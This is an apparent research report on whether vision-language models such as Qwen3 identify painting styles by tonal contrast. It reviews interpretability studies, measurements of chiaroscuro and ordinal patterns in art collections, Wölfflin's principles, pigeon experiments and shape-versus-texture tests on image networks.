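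The new ranking may explain much of the difference. A historian has little reason to reject the common concepts that conditional probability ranks highly, such as human figures in drapery, because they suit many early modern paintings. The distinctive concepts that PMI ranks highly are more obviously wrong when they do not fit, and some, as with the Teniers painting, do not appear in the picture.

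Such mismatches would raise the number of irrelevant concepts even if Qwen3 relied on the same features. But the panel also changed, so the ranking is only a possible cause. Neither 10% nor 29% is a good estimate of how often the model relies on features that experts would reject.

The second version's conclusion gives the share of associated concepts that were relevant as 73%, but its counts work out to 71% (53 of 75). The researchers may have mistakenly used the share of coherent concepts from the other study, which was 73%.

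### The Sargent painting

In the Sargent case, concept 67 puzzled the historians. After a longer look, two of them suggested the resemblance in light and dark as a possible explanation, but Limpijankit and colleagues report no test of it on this painting.

One resemblance found on a second look is weak evidence, because resemblances are easy to find after the fact. The two historians were trying to explain a link that the method had already made, and 24 patches offer many properties to choose from. In the second version's blind test, the historians judged that 30% of the random concepts were reflected in the painting, even though nobody had asked them to look harder.

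Researchers could test the resemblance by giving new historians the Sargent and several sets of patches, only one of them from concept 67. The historians would choose the set closest to the painting in its light and shade. If they chose the concept 67 set much more often than expected by chance, the resemblance would be real. To find out whether Qwen3 relied on contrast, the researchers would still need to change the contrast in the painting.

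### Contrast as a sign of the Baroque

Concept nine, which supported the answer "Baroque", includes chiaroscuro. Art historians have long associated strong contrasts of light and shade with Baroque painting, and Heinrich Wölfflin's formal criteria for the style include the handling of light. Few art historians would be surprised if a model used chiaroscuro to recognise a Caravaggio, so whether tonal contrast is an unexpected cue depends on the style.

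If strong contrast raises Qwen3's score for Baroque, it should have pushed the Sargent towards Baroque, not Realism. Contrast could still have contributed to the Realism label if the model distinguishes between kinds of contrast, such as a spotlit figure in a dark room and a white dress in daylight, or if other features had already made Baroque unlikely. In either case, the model would not simply be treating strong contrast as a sign of Realism.

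### Doré's prints and the forest

The second version of the paper omits the Sargent and describes two more general differences between Qwen3 and the historians, which Limpijankit and colleagues call "concept multiplicity" and "content bias".

The example of concept multiplicity is Dante Gabriel Rossetti's *The Garland* (1873), which Qwen3 correctly classified as Romanticism. One of the concepts associated with the painting consists mainly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white prints illustrating Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The historians judged this concept irrelevant, probably because the prints differ from the painting in colour, medium and subject. When they considered it alongside the painting's other active concepts, they could see that all of them indicated Romanticism.

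The researchers distinguish this from a unit that responds to unrelated things, because the Doré patches share several properties of form and content. On this account, the model uses whichever of these properties suits the image. The same concept also appeared for Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death*, a Northern Renaissance painting that Qwen3 wrongly called Baroque.

Two paintings are weak evidence for this account. If the same concept can explain "Romanticism" for a Rossetti and "Baroque" for a Bruegel, it might explain almost any answer. The matching method may also have assigned the concept to a painting in which it was not active.

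A simpler explanation is that the model adds up evidence with fixed weights, as the linear probe does. If the Doré concept had positive weights for both Romanticism and Baroque, the choice between them would depend on the other concepts. Concepts that support more than one style are probably uncommon, since most concepts in the first version supported only one.

Concept multiplicity is also relevant to the Sargent. Concept 67's patches may share properties other than light-dark contrast, and the contrast may have played no part in the model's answer.

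Content bias means relying on the subject of a picture more than experts would. Qwen3 associated a concept showing trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. The historians agreed that nature is important in much Romantic art, but they did not connect the concept with the style when they saw it on its own. The researchers suggest that this may be related to a known bias towards objects in vision-language models.

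In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas asked three models, two of them from the Qwen family, increasingly difficult questions about the emotions in artworks. In a qualitative expert evaluation, the models recognised content surprisingly well and did best on concrete images. This ability makes content an easy source of cues, though it doesn't show that the models rely on content too much.

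Content bias is compatible with the finding by Mahner and colleagues that image networks rely more on visual properties than people do. A model could easily rely on visual properties more than the ordinary participants in that study did, but less than the Columbia historians, who have learned to look beyond a painting's subject.

If content bias is common, that is another reason to doubt that concept 67 represents only tonal contrast. Strong contrast often comes with particular subjects, such as candlelit rooms or figures in black coats, and the model may be responding to those subjects.

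### Disagreement about the labels

These comparisons treat the WikiArt label as the correct answer, but the historians often disagreed with it. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two sets of labels for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa between a historian and WikiArt was 0.55, which means the historians matched WikiArt on about 64% of the 50 paintings. The set included ten paintings from each of five styles, so a historian choosing randomly among the styles would match WikiArt 20% of the time, and (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.80 is 0.55. The historians agreed with one another about as much, scoring 0.52 on a version of kappa for several raters.

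Qwen3 matched WikiArt's labels on 70% of the same paintings, because the researchers had chosen the paintings to reflect its usual accuracy. It agreed with WikiArt slightly more often than the average historian did. This does not make it a better judge of style, since it may have learned WikiArt's labelling habits. A cue that predicts those habits can improve the model's score without being a good guide to how historians use the terms.

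Realism is a particularly uncertain label because its boundary with Romanticism is unclear. Some of the concepts that Qwen3 linked to Romanticism came mainly from paintings labeled "Realism". Even if contrast reliably predicted WikiArt's "Realism" label, a historian might dispute many of its predictions.

Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, also consider single labels too restrictive, because art historians often disagree about a painting's precise style. Their test set lists Jacques-Louis David's *The Death of Marat* under both Realism and Neoclassicism. But ambiguous labels don't explain every error, since CLIP, one of the models they tested, classified both that painting and the *Mona Lisa* as Minimalism.

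### Recognising the painting itself

Qwen3 could also have reached the right answer by recognising the Sargent. WikiArt is a public website, and vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images and captions from the internet. If the training data paired this painting with the words "Sargent" and "Realism", the model would not need to use its light and shade. The resemblance to concept 67 could then be real but unrelated to the answer.

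When Strafforello and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the style of well-known paintings, it often named the artist and title as well. It labelled 65% of the works in their selected test set correctly, compared with 52% of a much larger WikiArt sample. Art historians had chosen the works in the test set partly because they were difficult to classify, so the paintings' fame may have helped the model, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

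A painter's name can affect a model's answer. When the prompt included the artist and the year, the accuracy of LLaVA, an older model, rose from 39% to 59% on one collection of museum paintings but did not improve on WikiArt. Sargent was among the 20 painters LLaVA named most often for WikiArt paintings, but it identified the right artist less than 1% of the time. A model may therefore produce a painter's name without recognising his work. Asking Qwen3 who painted the Sargent would be a simple first check. A correct answer would leave open the possibility that the name determined the style, but would not prove it.

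*Leveraging Vision–language Models for Semantic Interpretation of Historical Paintings* (Kanazawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compared models' interpretations of religious paintings with museum descriptions. The models received the image, the catalogue information, or both. Catalogue information brought their interpretations closer to the museum's, while the image made little difference. This suggests that the models relied more on language than on the images. But museum descriptions contain much that nobody could learn from looking at a painting, and the scores depended strongly on the content of those descriptions. Writing an interpretation is also a different task from choosing one of five styles.

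Some of the Columbia results suggest that Qwen3 responds to what is in the picture. Blurring the patches linked to a style reduced its confidence more than blurring random patches did, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases. But this does not rule out memory, because a model might recognise a famous painting by those same patches.

The Columbia team plans to test models on images that the models cannot have memorised. Kathleen McKeown, the computer scientist who leads the project with the art historian Noam Elcott, says in Columbia News' *An Interdisciplinary Project Investigates Art Images and AI* (2026) that nobody has scraped a collection of architectural images held by the university to train a large vision-language model. She expects these images to help separate the effect of texts about style from the effect of visual features.

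This would be a useful test of whether a model can identify the style of an image it has not seen before. Less familiar buildings would be better for this, because the training data may include other photographs of a well-known building. Results for architecture would not establish what happened with the Sargent. The closest equivalent test for that case would use an unpublished Realist painting.

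### Shadows on scanned pages

A model may also respond to contrast that comes from the reproduction rather than the artwork. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Toumarkine and Vidal-Gorène found this in a study of 19th-century decorative arts. They wanted to trace how Islamic ornament spread through European ceramics and pattern books, and first checked which visual properties existing image networks picked up.

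They gave VGG-16, the photograph classifier that Mahner and colleagues studied, 381 photographs of ceramics and 248 scans of printed pages. They converted the images to greyscale, recorded the network's activations and grouped similar images automatically. The network did not name categories, so the results show which images it represented as similar, not how it would have classified them.

The results for the ceramics made art-historical sense. The images differed mainly in the shape of the object, from tall bottles to flat plates, and then in the density of its decoration. Heat maps showed the strongest activations along the outlines and on the ornamented surfaces.

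For the printed pages, however, one of the main differences seemed to combine layout density with tonal contrast, but the heat maps were strongest in the corners, where the scans showed page borders and shadows from the binding. Pages from the same volume often ended up in the same group, partly because they had similar borders and shadows. The contrast in these areas was irrelevant to researchers interested in ornament.

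Toumarkine and Vidal-Gorène then cropped the borders and repeated the analysis. Several groups collapsed or changed, and pages with isolated motifs separated more clearly from pages with continuous patterns. The borders had therefore influenced the original grouping. The researchers had no correct labels to compare the groups with, so they judged the improvement by eye.

They could remove the shadows by cropping because the shadows lay outside the printed design. In a photograph of a painting, uneven lighting or a change in exposure alters how the painted surface itself looks. The contrast in the Sargent file may therefore come partly from Sargent and partly from the photographer, and cropping cannot separate the two.

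## Measurements of light and dark in paintings

If the light and shade in the Sargent are a real sign of its style, paintings of different styles must differ in tone. Researchers can test this on the paintings themselves, without using a model. Art historians described such differences long before researchers measured them in collections of up to about 137,000 images. The results suggest that the arrangement of light and dark carries information about style, but far too little to identify the style of a single painting.

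### Wölfflin's five pairs

In 1915, the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin proposed five pairs of opposed principles for distinguishing Renaissance from Baroque art. He compared works by how they look, setting aside subject matter and expression.

| Pair | Renaissance side | Baroque side |
|---|---|---|
| Linear / painterly | Clear outlines | Soft edges, with an emphasis on light, colour and texture |
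| Planar / recessional | Flat layers, parallel to the surface | Movement into depth |
| Closed / open form | A composition complete within its frame | A scene that seems to continue beyond the frame |
| Multiplicity / unity | Distinct figures and objects | Parts that blend into a whole |
| Absolute / relative clarity | Every object in sharp detail | Objects partly lost in haze or shadow |

Of Wölfflin's five pairs of concepts, light and dark matter most in the first (linear and painterly) and the last (absolute and relative clarity). In a linear portrait, a contour shows where a black sleeve ends, while in a painterly one the sleeve may merge with the background in shadow, so that viewers work out the shape of the arm from its lit parts. Wölfflin's contemporary Alois Riegl drew a similar distinction between "haptic" art, which shows objects as separate, tangible things, and "optic" art, which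 uses light, colour and shadow to join them in deep space.

Wölfflin was interested in whether light and dark separate the parts of a picture or merge them. An engraving with hard black lines on white paper is linear and has strong contrast, while a misty landscape is painterly and has very little. But none of his pairs is a scale of tonal contrast, and a single contrast value cannot show whether the parts are separate or merged.

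### Chiaroscuro and tenebrism

Chiaroscuro is closer to what the Columbia historians noticed in the Sargent. Correa-Herran, Aleem and Grzywacz note in *Evolution of Neuroaesthetic Variables in Portrait Paintings throughout the Renaissance* (2020) that chiaroscuro draws attention to the important parts of a painting as well as modelling solid forms. Tenebrism is an extreme version in which darkness fills most of the canvas and a harsh light falls on the figures. Art historians associate it with Caravaggio and his followers.

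Correa-Herran and colleagues measured chiaroscuro in 456 Renaissance portraits by 53 painters, using two indices. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, these are:

Extremes index = 1 − 2 × (average distance of the pixels from black or white, whichever is nearer)

Intensities index = median of the lighter pixels − median of the darker pixels

A chosen percentile separates lighter pixels from darker ones. The researchers added the intensities index because an entirely black canvas would score 1 on the extremes index. A portrait by Caravaggio scored 0.75 for extremes and 0.83 for intensities, compared with 0.33 and 0.09 for one by Andrea Mantegna, who worked about a century earlier.

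Both indices rose abruptly in the 1480s and then levelled off. Caravaggio's portraits scored above the trend on the intensities index, and Jan van Eyck's on the extremes index. Leonardo da Vinci's did not stand out on either, although many historians credit him with bringing chiaroscuro to its full potential. The researchers did not classify the *Mona Lisa*, for example, as a chiaroscuro portrait.

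The rise is clear on average, but individual portraits vary widely. The rank correlation between date and the extremes index (Kendall's tau) was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means the later of two randomly chosen portraits has the higher index about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if date made no difference.

The study assigned painters to periods by year of birth, which makes Caravaggio, born in 1571, a Mannerist, although most textbooks treat him as a founder of Baroque painting. A classifier could therefore learn to associate extreme contrast with either style, depending on who labelled the training images.

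### Brightness in large collections

*Large-Scale Quantitative Analysis of Painting Arts* (Kim, Son and Jeong, 2014) measured the use of colours, the variety of colours and the "roughness" of brightness. According to Asian Scientist's *Tracking The Evolution Of Painting Styles*, the images came from the Web Gallery of Art, an online collection of more than 29,000 European works from the years 1000 to 1850.

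The roughness exponent, α, is calculated by treating the picture as a landscape in which brighter points are higher. The typical difference in height between two points grows with the distance d between them, roughly in proportion to d^α. If α is 0.5, points four times as far apart typically differ by twice as much. If α is near 0, neighbouring points differ almost as much as distant ones. Despite the name, a higher roughness exponent therefore indicates smoother changes over short distances.

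The exponent α increased as painters developed chiaroscuro and sfumato, the soft blending of tones. This fits the historical account, but it does not show that contrast became stronger, because α describes how painters arranged light and dark and would stay the same if every difference in brightness doubled.

*History of art paintings through the lens of entropy and complexity* (Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro, 2018) used a larger collection of 137,364 images from WikiArt and examined only squares of two by two pixels. *Two-by-two ordinal patterns in art paintings* (Tarozo, Pessa and colleagues, 2025) later refined the method on the same images.

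A square of four pixels might have brightness values 4 and 2 in the top row and 5 and 3 in the bottom row, or (4, 2, 5, 3) when read row by row. The computer replaces each value with its rank, starting from 0 for the darkest. The 2 becomes 0, the 3 becomes 1, the 4 becomes 2 and the 5 becomes 3, which gives the ordinal pattern [2031]. The computer then moves the square along by one pixel and repeats the process across the whole image. The share of each pattern in the total describes the painting.

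Four different values can be ordered in 24 ways. Sigaki and colleagues used these 24 patterns and broke ties by position. Tarozo and colleagues gave equal values the same rank, which raises the number of possible patterns to 75. For example, (3, 1, 6, 3) becomes [1021].

Sigaki and colleagues summarised each painting with two numbers. One is permutation entropy, where p₁ to p₂₄ are the shares of the patterns:

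H = [p₁ ln(1/p₁) + … + p₂₄ ln(1/p₂₄)] / ln 24

H is 0 if only one pattern occurs and 1 if all 24 are equally common. With four equally common patterns, it is ln 4 / ln 24, about 0.44. The other number, statistical complexity, is H multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the patterns occur. It is therefore zero for perfect order and for complete randomness, and positive for structured images in between.

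Clear outlines repeat a few patterns, so Sigaki and colleagues expected linear paintings to have lower entropy and higher complexity, and painterly ones the reverse. Average entropy was higher for modern art than for earlier art, and fell again after about 1950. They interpret this as a change from linear to painterly and back. But their earliest period runs from medieval art to Romanticism, so the averages cannot test Wölfflin's contrast between the Renaissance and the Baroque.

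With only these two numbers, standard classifiers identified the correct style out of 20 for about 18% of the paintings, compared with 5% for uniform guessing. Using the 75 patterns raised accuracy to 28%. Accuracy by style ranged from 72% for Neoclassicism to 6% for Abstract Art. Tarozo and colleagues contrast their overall accuracy with the figures above 70% for neural networks on similar tasks.

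These results are good evidence that very simple formal properties carry some information about style, but not evidence about tonal contrast, because ranks discard the size of the differences. The stark patch from the start of the report (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) and the soft one (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) both become [0011].

### Wölfflin's principles inside neural networks

In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that learn to classify styles organise paintings in a similar way to Wölfflin. They trained several image networks on 76,921 WikiArt paintings in 20 styles. The best network chose the right style for 64% of test paintings.

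The researchers added two narrow layers near the end of each network so that it would represent paintings more compactly. They then ran a separate collection of paintings through the networks and found the directions along which the activations varied most. Art historians rated 1,000 of these paintings from 1 to 5 on each of Wölfflin's pairs, and the researchers compared the ratings with the paintings' positions along each direction.

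In every network, the direction with the most variation correlated best with the planar/recessional ratings (correlations of 0.37 to 0.53). The direction with the second most variation correlated best with the linear/painterly ratings (0.26 to 0.48). The networks also placed the paintings in rough chronological order, although the training labels contained no dates.

Elgammal and colleagues overstate their results when they say these show that Wölfflin's theories about style change "can be quantifiably verified". Even a correlation of 0.48 means that the direction shares only about 23% of its variance with the linear/painterly ratings. They also report that one of the first five directions in each network had almost no correlation with any of the pairs. One such direction separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, a distinction that the pairs do not capture.

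The study also does not establish which visual properties the networks used. Elgammal and colleagues list contrast between light and dark as a possibility but did not test it separately. They argue that the networks relied on form, not subject matter, because Renaissance paintings, many of them religious, lay close to abstract and Pop works. But they observe that the main direction seems to separate figurative art from distorted figures and abstraction. Recognisable people are part of a painting's subject matter, so the results do not rule out that the networks used subject matter.

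Ghildyal, Wang and Liu, in *WP-CLIP* (2025), tried to predict the five principles directly. They started from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and turned each pair of principles into a scale:

Painterly score = match with "Painterly" / (match with "Linear" + match with "Painterly")

CLIP's original scores had almost no relation to human ratings, with rank correlations between −0.06 and 0.06. Ghildyal and colleagues then trained CLIP on 1,000 real paintings that people had rated on the five pairs, and tested it on 800 computer-generated artworks. The correlations rose to between 0.30 and 0.57, with the highest for linear/painterly.

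The poor original scores may be due more to how CLIP interpreted the terms than to how it represented the images. Its activations could have distinguished soft edges from hard ones even if it had not learned to connect them with the term "Painterly". A linear probe on the original model's activations would help settle this.

Linear/painterly was also the easiest scale for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged 18 of 20 image pairs correctly when the human ratings were far apart. On multiplicity/unity it judged 8 of 20 correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A painterly picture may differ from a linear one in its brushwork, edges and colour as well as its light, so success on the linear/painterly scale does not show that a model has recognised a tonal property.

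### From a collection to a single painting

A tonal difference between styles can be clear across a collection but barely help identify the style of any one painting. Suppose a hypothetical collection has 500 paintings in each of five styles, and 60% of the Realist paintings and 40% of the others have strong contrast. With so many paintings, that difference would be far too large to be due to chance. Yet 300 Realist paintings and 800 others would have strong contrast, so a painting with strong contrast would have only a 27% chance of being Realist (300 of 1,100), compared with 20% for a painting picked at random from the collection.

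Sigaki and colleagues compared the averages of two measurements across 92 styles and found significant differences for about 92% of the pairs of styles. However, classifying paintings by these measurements gave the correct style only 18% of the time. Large samples make even small differences between averages statistically significant, but paintings within a style still vary a great deal.

This variation comes partly from the styles themselves. Kim, Elgammal and Mazzone point out in *Proxy Learning of Visual Concepts of Fine Art Paintings from Styles* (2022) that styles are seldom uniform and often include elements of earlier styles. Averages can also hide how painters work. The review *Beauty in artistic expressions through the eyes of networks and physics* notes that variety in a period's pictures may come from different painters or from the same painters working in several styles.

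A weak cue can still help a classifier that combines it with many others. Contrast could therefore have slightly raised Qwen3's score for Realism without being the reason for its answer.

### Varnish, photographs and the choice of works

All these studies measured digital images, not the paintings. Old varnish can dim a picture's whites, and a cloudy surface can scatter light into its blacks. The table shows how simplified versions of these changes would affect four measures. "Dimmed" reduces every value in the stark patch by a fifth, and "hazy" adds 0.1 to every value.

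| Patch | RMS contrast | Michelson contrast | Extremes index | Ordinal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | [0011] |
| Dimmed: 0.08, 0.08, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.64 | [0011] |
| Hazy: 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | [0011] |
| Uniformly dark: 0.05 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | [0000] |

Dimming lowers RMS contrast but not Michelson contrast, while haze lowers Michelson contrast but not RMS contrast. Neither changes the ordinal pattern, which is an advantage when photographs come from many sources. The extremes index needs to be used with another measure because, as the last row shows, a patch with no contrast scores higher on it than the stark patch.

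Correa-Herran and colleagues took their portraits from a library whose images came from institutions with no common standard for lighting or colour balance. They acknowledge that ageing and restoration could have especially distorted measurements of chiaroscuro, but argue that such noise does not invalidate statistically significant trends. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to date, but older paintings have had longer to deteriorate. The portraits also include tempera, fresco and oil, and Italian painters were moving from tempera to oil in the late 15th century. Oil paint allows deeper darks, so part of the rise in the 1480s may reflect the new medium. That would still be a real change in how portraits looked, but it would not show that painters had changed their ideas about light.

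A different weakness of ordinal patterns is that they can come from the photograph or image file rather than the painting. The most useful of the 75 patterns for predicting style was [0000], four equal pixels, which accounted for 12% of the classifier's accuracy. It is common in flat areas of colour, such as those in hard-edged abstract paintings, but a photograph that turns deep shadows solid black will also produce it, and image compression can too.

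Image resolution also affects the measurements. Tarozo and colleagues measured Georges Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* at a range of sizes, up to about 30,000 by 20,000 pixels. The share of the pattern [0000] rose from zero in the smallest version to 0.24% in the largest, where individual brushstrokes can cover many pixels. The rest of the distribution stayed fairly stable. Across the whole collection, image size was almost unrelated to how far a painting departed from the average mix of patterns. This suggests that image size had little effect on the overall results, but this comparison could miss an effect on a single pattern.

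The choice of works may matter more than the quality of the images. WikiArt contains mainly Western art and is skewed towards male artists and the 20th century. More than half of the works in Sigaki and colleagues' collection date from after 1912. A smooth historical trend may partly reflect the preferences of the people who compiled the dataset or wrote the art-historical literature, according to TheScienceBreaker's *math reveals the evolution of composition in paintings*, an account of a related study of landscapes.

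WikiArt's users also supply the style labels, which historians often dispute. Elgammal and colleagues discarded "Symbolism" because so many of its paintings were mislabelled. They also merged "Contemporary Realism" and "New Realism" with "Realism". An average contrast for the merged category would combine 19th-century canvases with much later work, so it would help little in judging the Sargent.

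Random splits can also put paintings by one artist in both the training and test sets, so a classifier may partly learn the habits of prolific painters. Holding out all the works of some painters would show how much of the 18% or 28% depends on this.

### Computational formalism and its critics

Using computers to study art through its visual form is called "computational formalism", which is also the title of a book that Walton and Harth cite. A common objection is that it leaves out context. Art historians identify styles from the physical work together with the culture and period in which it was made. A brightness measurement cannot tell a 17th-century Baroque painting from a skilful modern imitation, although the date and circumstances would settle the question.

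Wölfflin thought that the change from linear to painterly followed something like a natural law. Sigaki and colleagues report that the philosopher Jason Gaiger rejects this and treats Wölfflin's paired terms, such as linear and painterly, as purely descriptive, with no fixed order in history. On that view, a measurement can show that one painting is more painterly than another, but not why painting changed.

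*There Is a Digital Art History* argues that large vision models have learned from online images that favour an exclusionary canon, so anyone who uses one to study pictures is also studying the model. This is a serious problem for Elgammal and colleagues' method and for the Columbia study. It applies less to RMS contrast or ordinal patterns, which involve no training, although the collections being measured can have the same bias.

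Elgammal and colleagues defend formal methods mainly on grounds of scale. Wölfflin argued from selected pairs of works, and nobody could have assembled enough examples by hand to test his principles properly. They also cite the media theorist Lev Manovich, who argues that computation continues the traditional methods of the humanities on a larger scale. They chose Wölfflin's theory because its emphasis on form and comparison suits machine learning, and they accept that art historians now use many other methods. In Cosmos' *A scientific guide to Western art*, the artist Eleanor Gates-Stuart says of another computational study that such methods cannot capture the emotional and gestural side of painting, but she still considers the analysis a valuable model.

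The defence is convincing for the limited claim that formal properties vary with style, which can be true even if context matters. How much context matters depends on the style. Dramatic lighting is part of what historians mean by tenebrism, so measuring it measures part of what defines the style. Realism was largely a commitment to ordinary contemporary subjects. A painter could use the same light and shade for a field labourer or a Greek god, but only the labourer would be a typical Realist subject.

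## Experiments that change one visual property at a time

Paintings with strong contrast may also differ from low-contrast ones in painter, subject or paint, and a classifier could be responding to any of these differences. If researchers lower the contrast in an image of a single painting, its painter, subject and composition stay the same, so any change in the classifier's output must come from the edit.

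A correlation between a model's answers and tonal contrast cannot show whether the model relies on contrast. The model in the earlier example responds only to farm workers. If the workers appear in 80 of 100 high-contrast paintings and 20 of 100 low-contrast ones, the model's answers will correlate strongly with contrast, but lowering the contrast of all 200 paintings would not change any of its answers.

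These experiments work only if the edit changes nothing but the property being tested, which is hard to achieve in a picture. Edited images can also look unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the edit removed a cue the model needs.

### Pigeons, Monet and Picasso

Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained pigeons to tell the two painters apart and then showed them altered pictures. Rozdzenski (2018), in *Picasso, Monet And Pigeons*, reports that there were eight birds. Vokey and Tangen (2001) describe the training in *Learning an Artist's Style*, an unpublished conference poster. Each bird learned from ten Monets and ten cubist Picassos. Training continued until about 90% of the bird's responses were to the right painter in two successive rounds, which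 took 6 to 22 rounds.

The two painters use different colours, so the researchers tested the pigeons on grey copies of the training pictures. Picasso's edges also tend to be sharper than Monet's, so they tested blurred copies too. The birds still told the painters apart in both tests. They did less well with mirrored pictures, and worse still with upside-down ones. According to Gizmodo, the birds failed with upside-down Monets but still recognised upside-down Picassos.

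The pigeons also responded correctly to paintings they had never seen. Birds trained to favour Monet responded more to paintings by other Impressionists than to paintings by cubists such as Georges Braque.

These tests show that the pigeons could manage without colour or without sharp edges, but not that they ignored either cue. A pigeon that had learned both could have relied on edges in the grey pictures and on colour in the blurred ones. Pictures that were both grey and blurred would have prevented the birds from substituting one cue for the other.

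Neither the greyscale test nor the blurring test removed tonal contrast. A grey copy of a painting keeps the differences in lightness, and a blurred copy keeps the broad areas of light and dark. A bird that had learned how each painter arranges those areas would have passed both tests.

Vokey and Tangen showed that a simple system can behave like the pigeons. They simulated 20 birds, and for each one they took ten random squares of 100 by 100 pixels from every training picture. From each bird's 200 squares, the program extracted recurring patterns of pixel values, starting with those that accounted for the most variation. A simple linear classifier then learned to predict the painter from the strength of each pattern.

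About eight patterns were enough to reproduce the pigeons' results on the grey, blurred, mirrored and upside-down pictures. Much like the pigeons, simulated birds trained to favour Monet accepted new paintings by Cézanne and rejected those by Braque, with Delacroix in between. The match shows that a system could pass all of these tests without representing objects or having any knowledge of art, but it does not prove that pigeons use the same patterns.

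The task was also easy in that it required a choice between only two categories. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* notes that animals can often make such a choice with a shortcut that would fail with more categories, so its experiment used four at once. Monet and Picasso also differ in so many ways that even bees can learn to tell them apart, as *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2012) reports. Realism and Romanticism would be a much harder pair, since even art historians struggle to separate them.

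### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers can test a cue by removing it or by pairing it with another cue that suggests a different answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) took the second approach with shape and texture. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In its best-known example, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant.

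The experiment tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their response to an image from small neighbouring areas. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave the altered cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% of being a black swan. That left about 0.1% for all other categories, including cats. A close-up of elephant skin with no animal outline scored 81.4% for elephant, so the cat's shape had some effect, but not enough for the network to recognise a cat.

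Geirhos and Michaelis concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are strongly biased towards texture, whereas people mostly rely on shape. The ResNet-50 architecture learned to rely on shape instead when they trained it on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the preference for texture depended on the training pictures. Many later studies still treated texture bias as a general property of CNNs.

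### Removing shape, texture or colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to both the pictures and the way people answered. The repainted surfaces carried colours and fragments of outline as well as texture, and the texture covered the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the image than the shape category. Participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

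Even with perfect pictures, the cue a model follows in a conflict may simply be the more conspicuous one. The model may still depend on the other cue when the two don't conflict. To find out how much a model depends on a cue, Burgert and colleagues removed the cue and measured the loss of accuracy.

They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and prepared four altered versions of each:

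- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a bilateral filter, which preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participant then chose its category from a list of names instead of silhouettes. Twelve networks classified the same images. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

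| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

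The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, but almost three quarters when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted, so the architecture alone does not determine how much the network relies on local shape.

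The edits were not equally strong, which makes the comparison between shape and texture less reliable. In the researchers' check on 800 ImageNet photographs, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, by their measures, while a bilateral filter at almost the same setting left about 52% of the texture. The network might have lost much more accuracy if they had removed as much texture as shape, but they did not do this because stronger smoothing also damages outlines. They acknowledge that no edit isolates a property perfectly and that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which may confuse a model.

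Comparisons within a single column of the table avoid this problem, since people and networks saw the same edit. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. This network depended on texture more than people did, though it depended even more on local shape. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that the basic network uses texture more than people do and that training can change which cues a network uses.

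CLIP came closest to people on every edit except removing colour, where EfficientNet, another CNN, was very slightly closer. This matters for the Columbia study because CLIP, like Qwen3, learned from images paired with language. But CLIP only scores how well a picture matches a text, and the test used photographs of objects. Finding out how Qwen3 classifies paintings would require running the test on Qwen3 with paintings.

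### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on 15 datasets, five each of ordinary photographs, medical images and remote sensing, which here means pictures of the ground from above. The datasets had different numbers of categories, so the researchers adjusted the scores for guessing:

Relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

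With ten categories, chance accuracy is 10%. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% therefore keeps (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of its above-chance accuracy.

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most on ordinary photographs. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour greatly reduced performance, as one might expect when doctors diagnose using stains or the colour of a skin lesion. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Reducing texture had a moderate effect on performance for images of tissue and blood cells but little effect for images of retinas and skin.

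For the aerial views, reducing texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five datasets. Fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above, and few have a distinctive outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably, probably because colour is a good guide to land cover.

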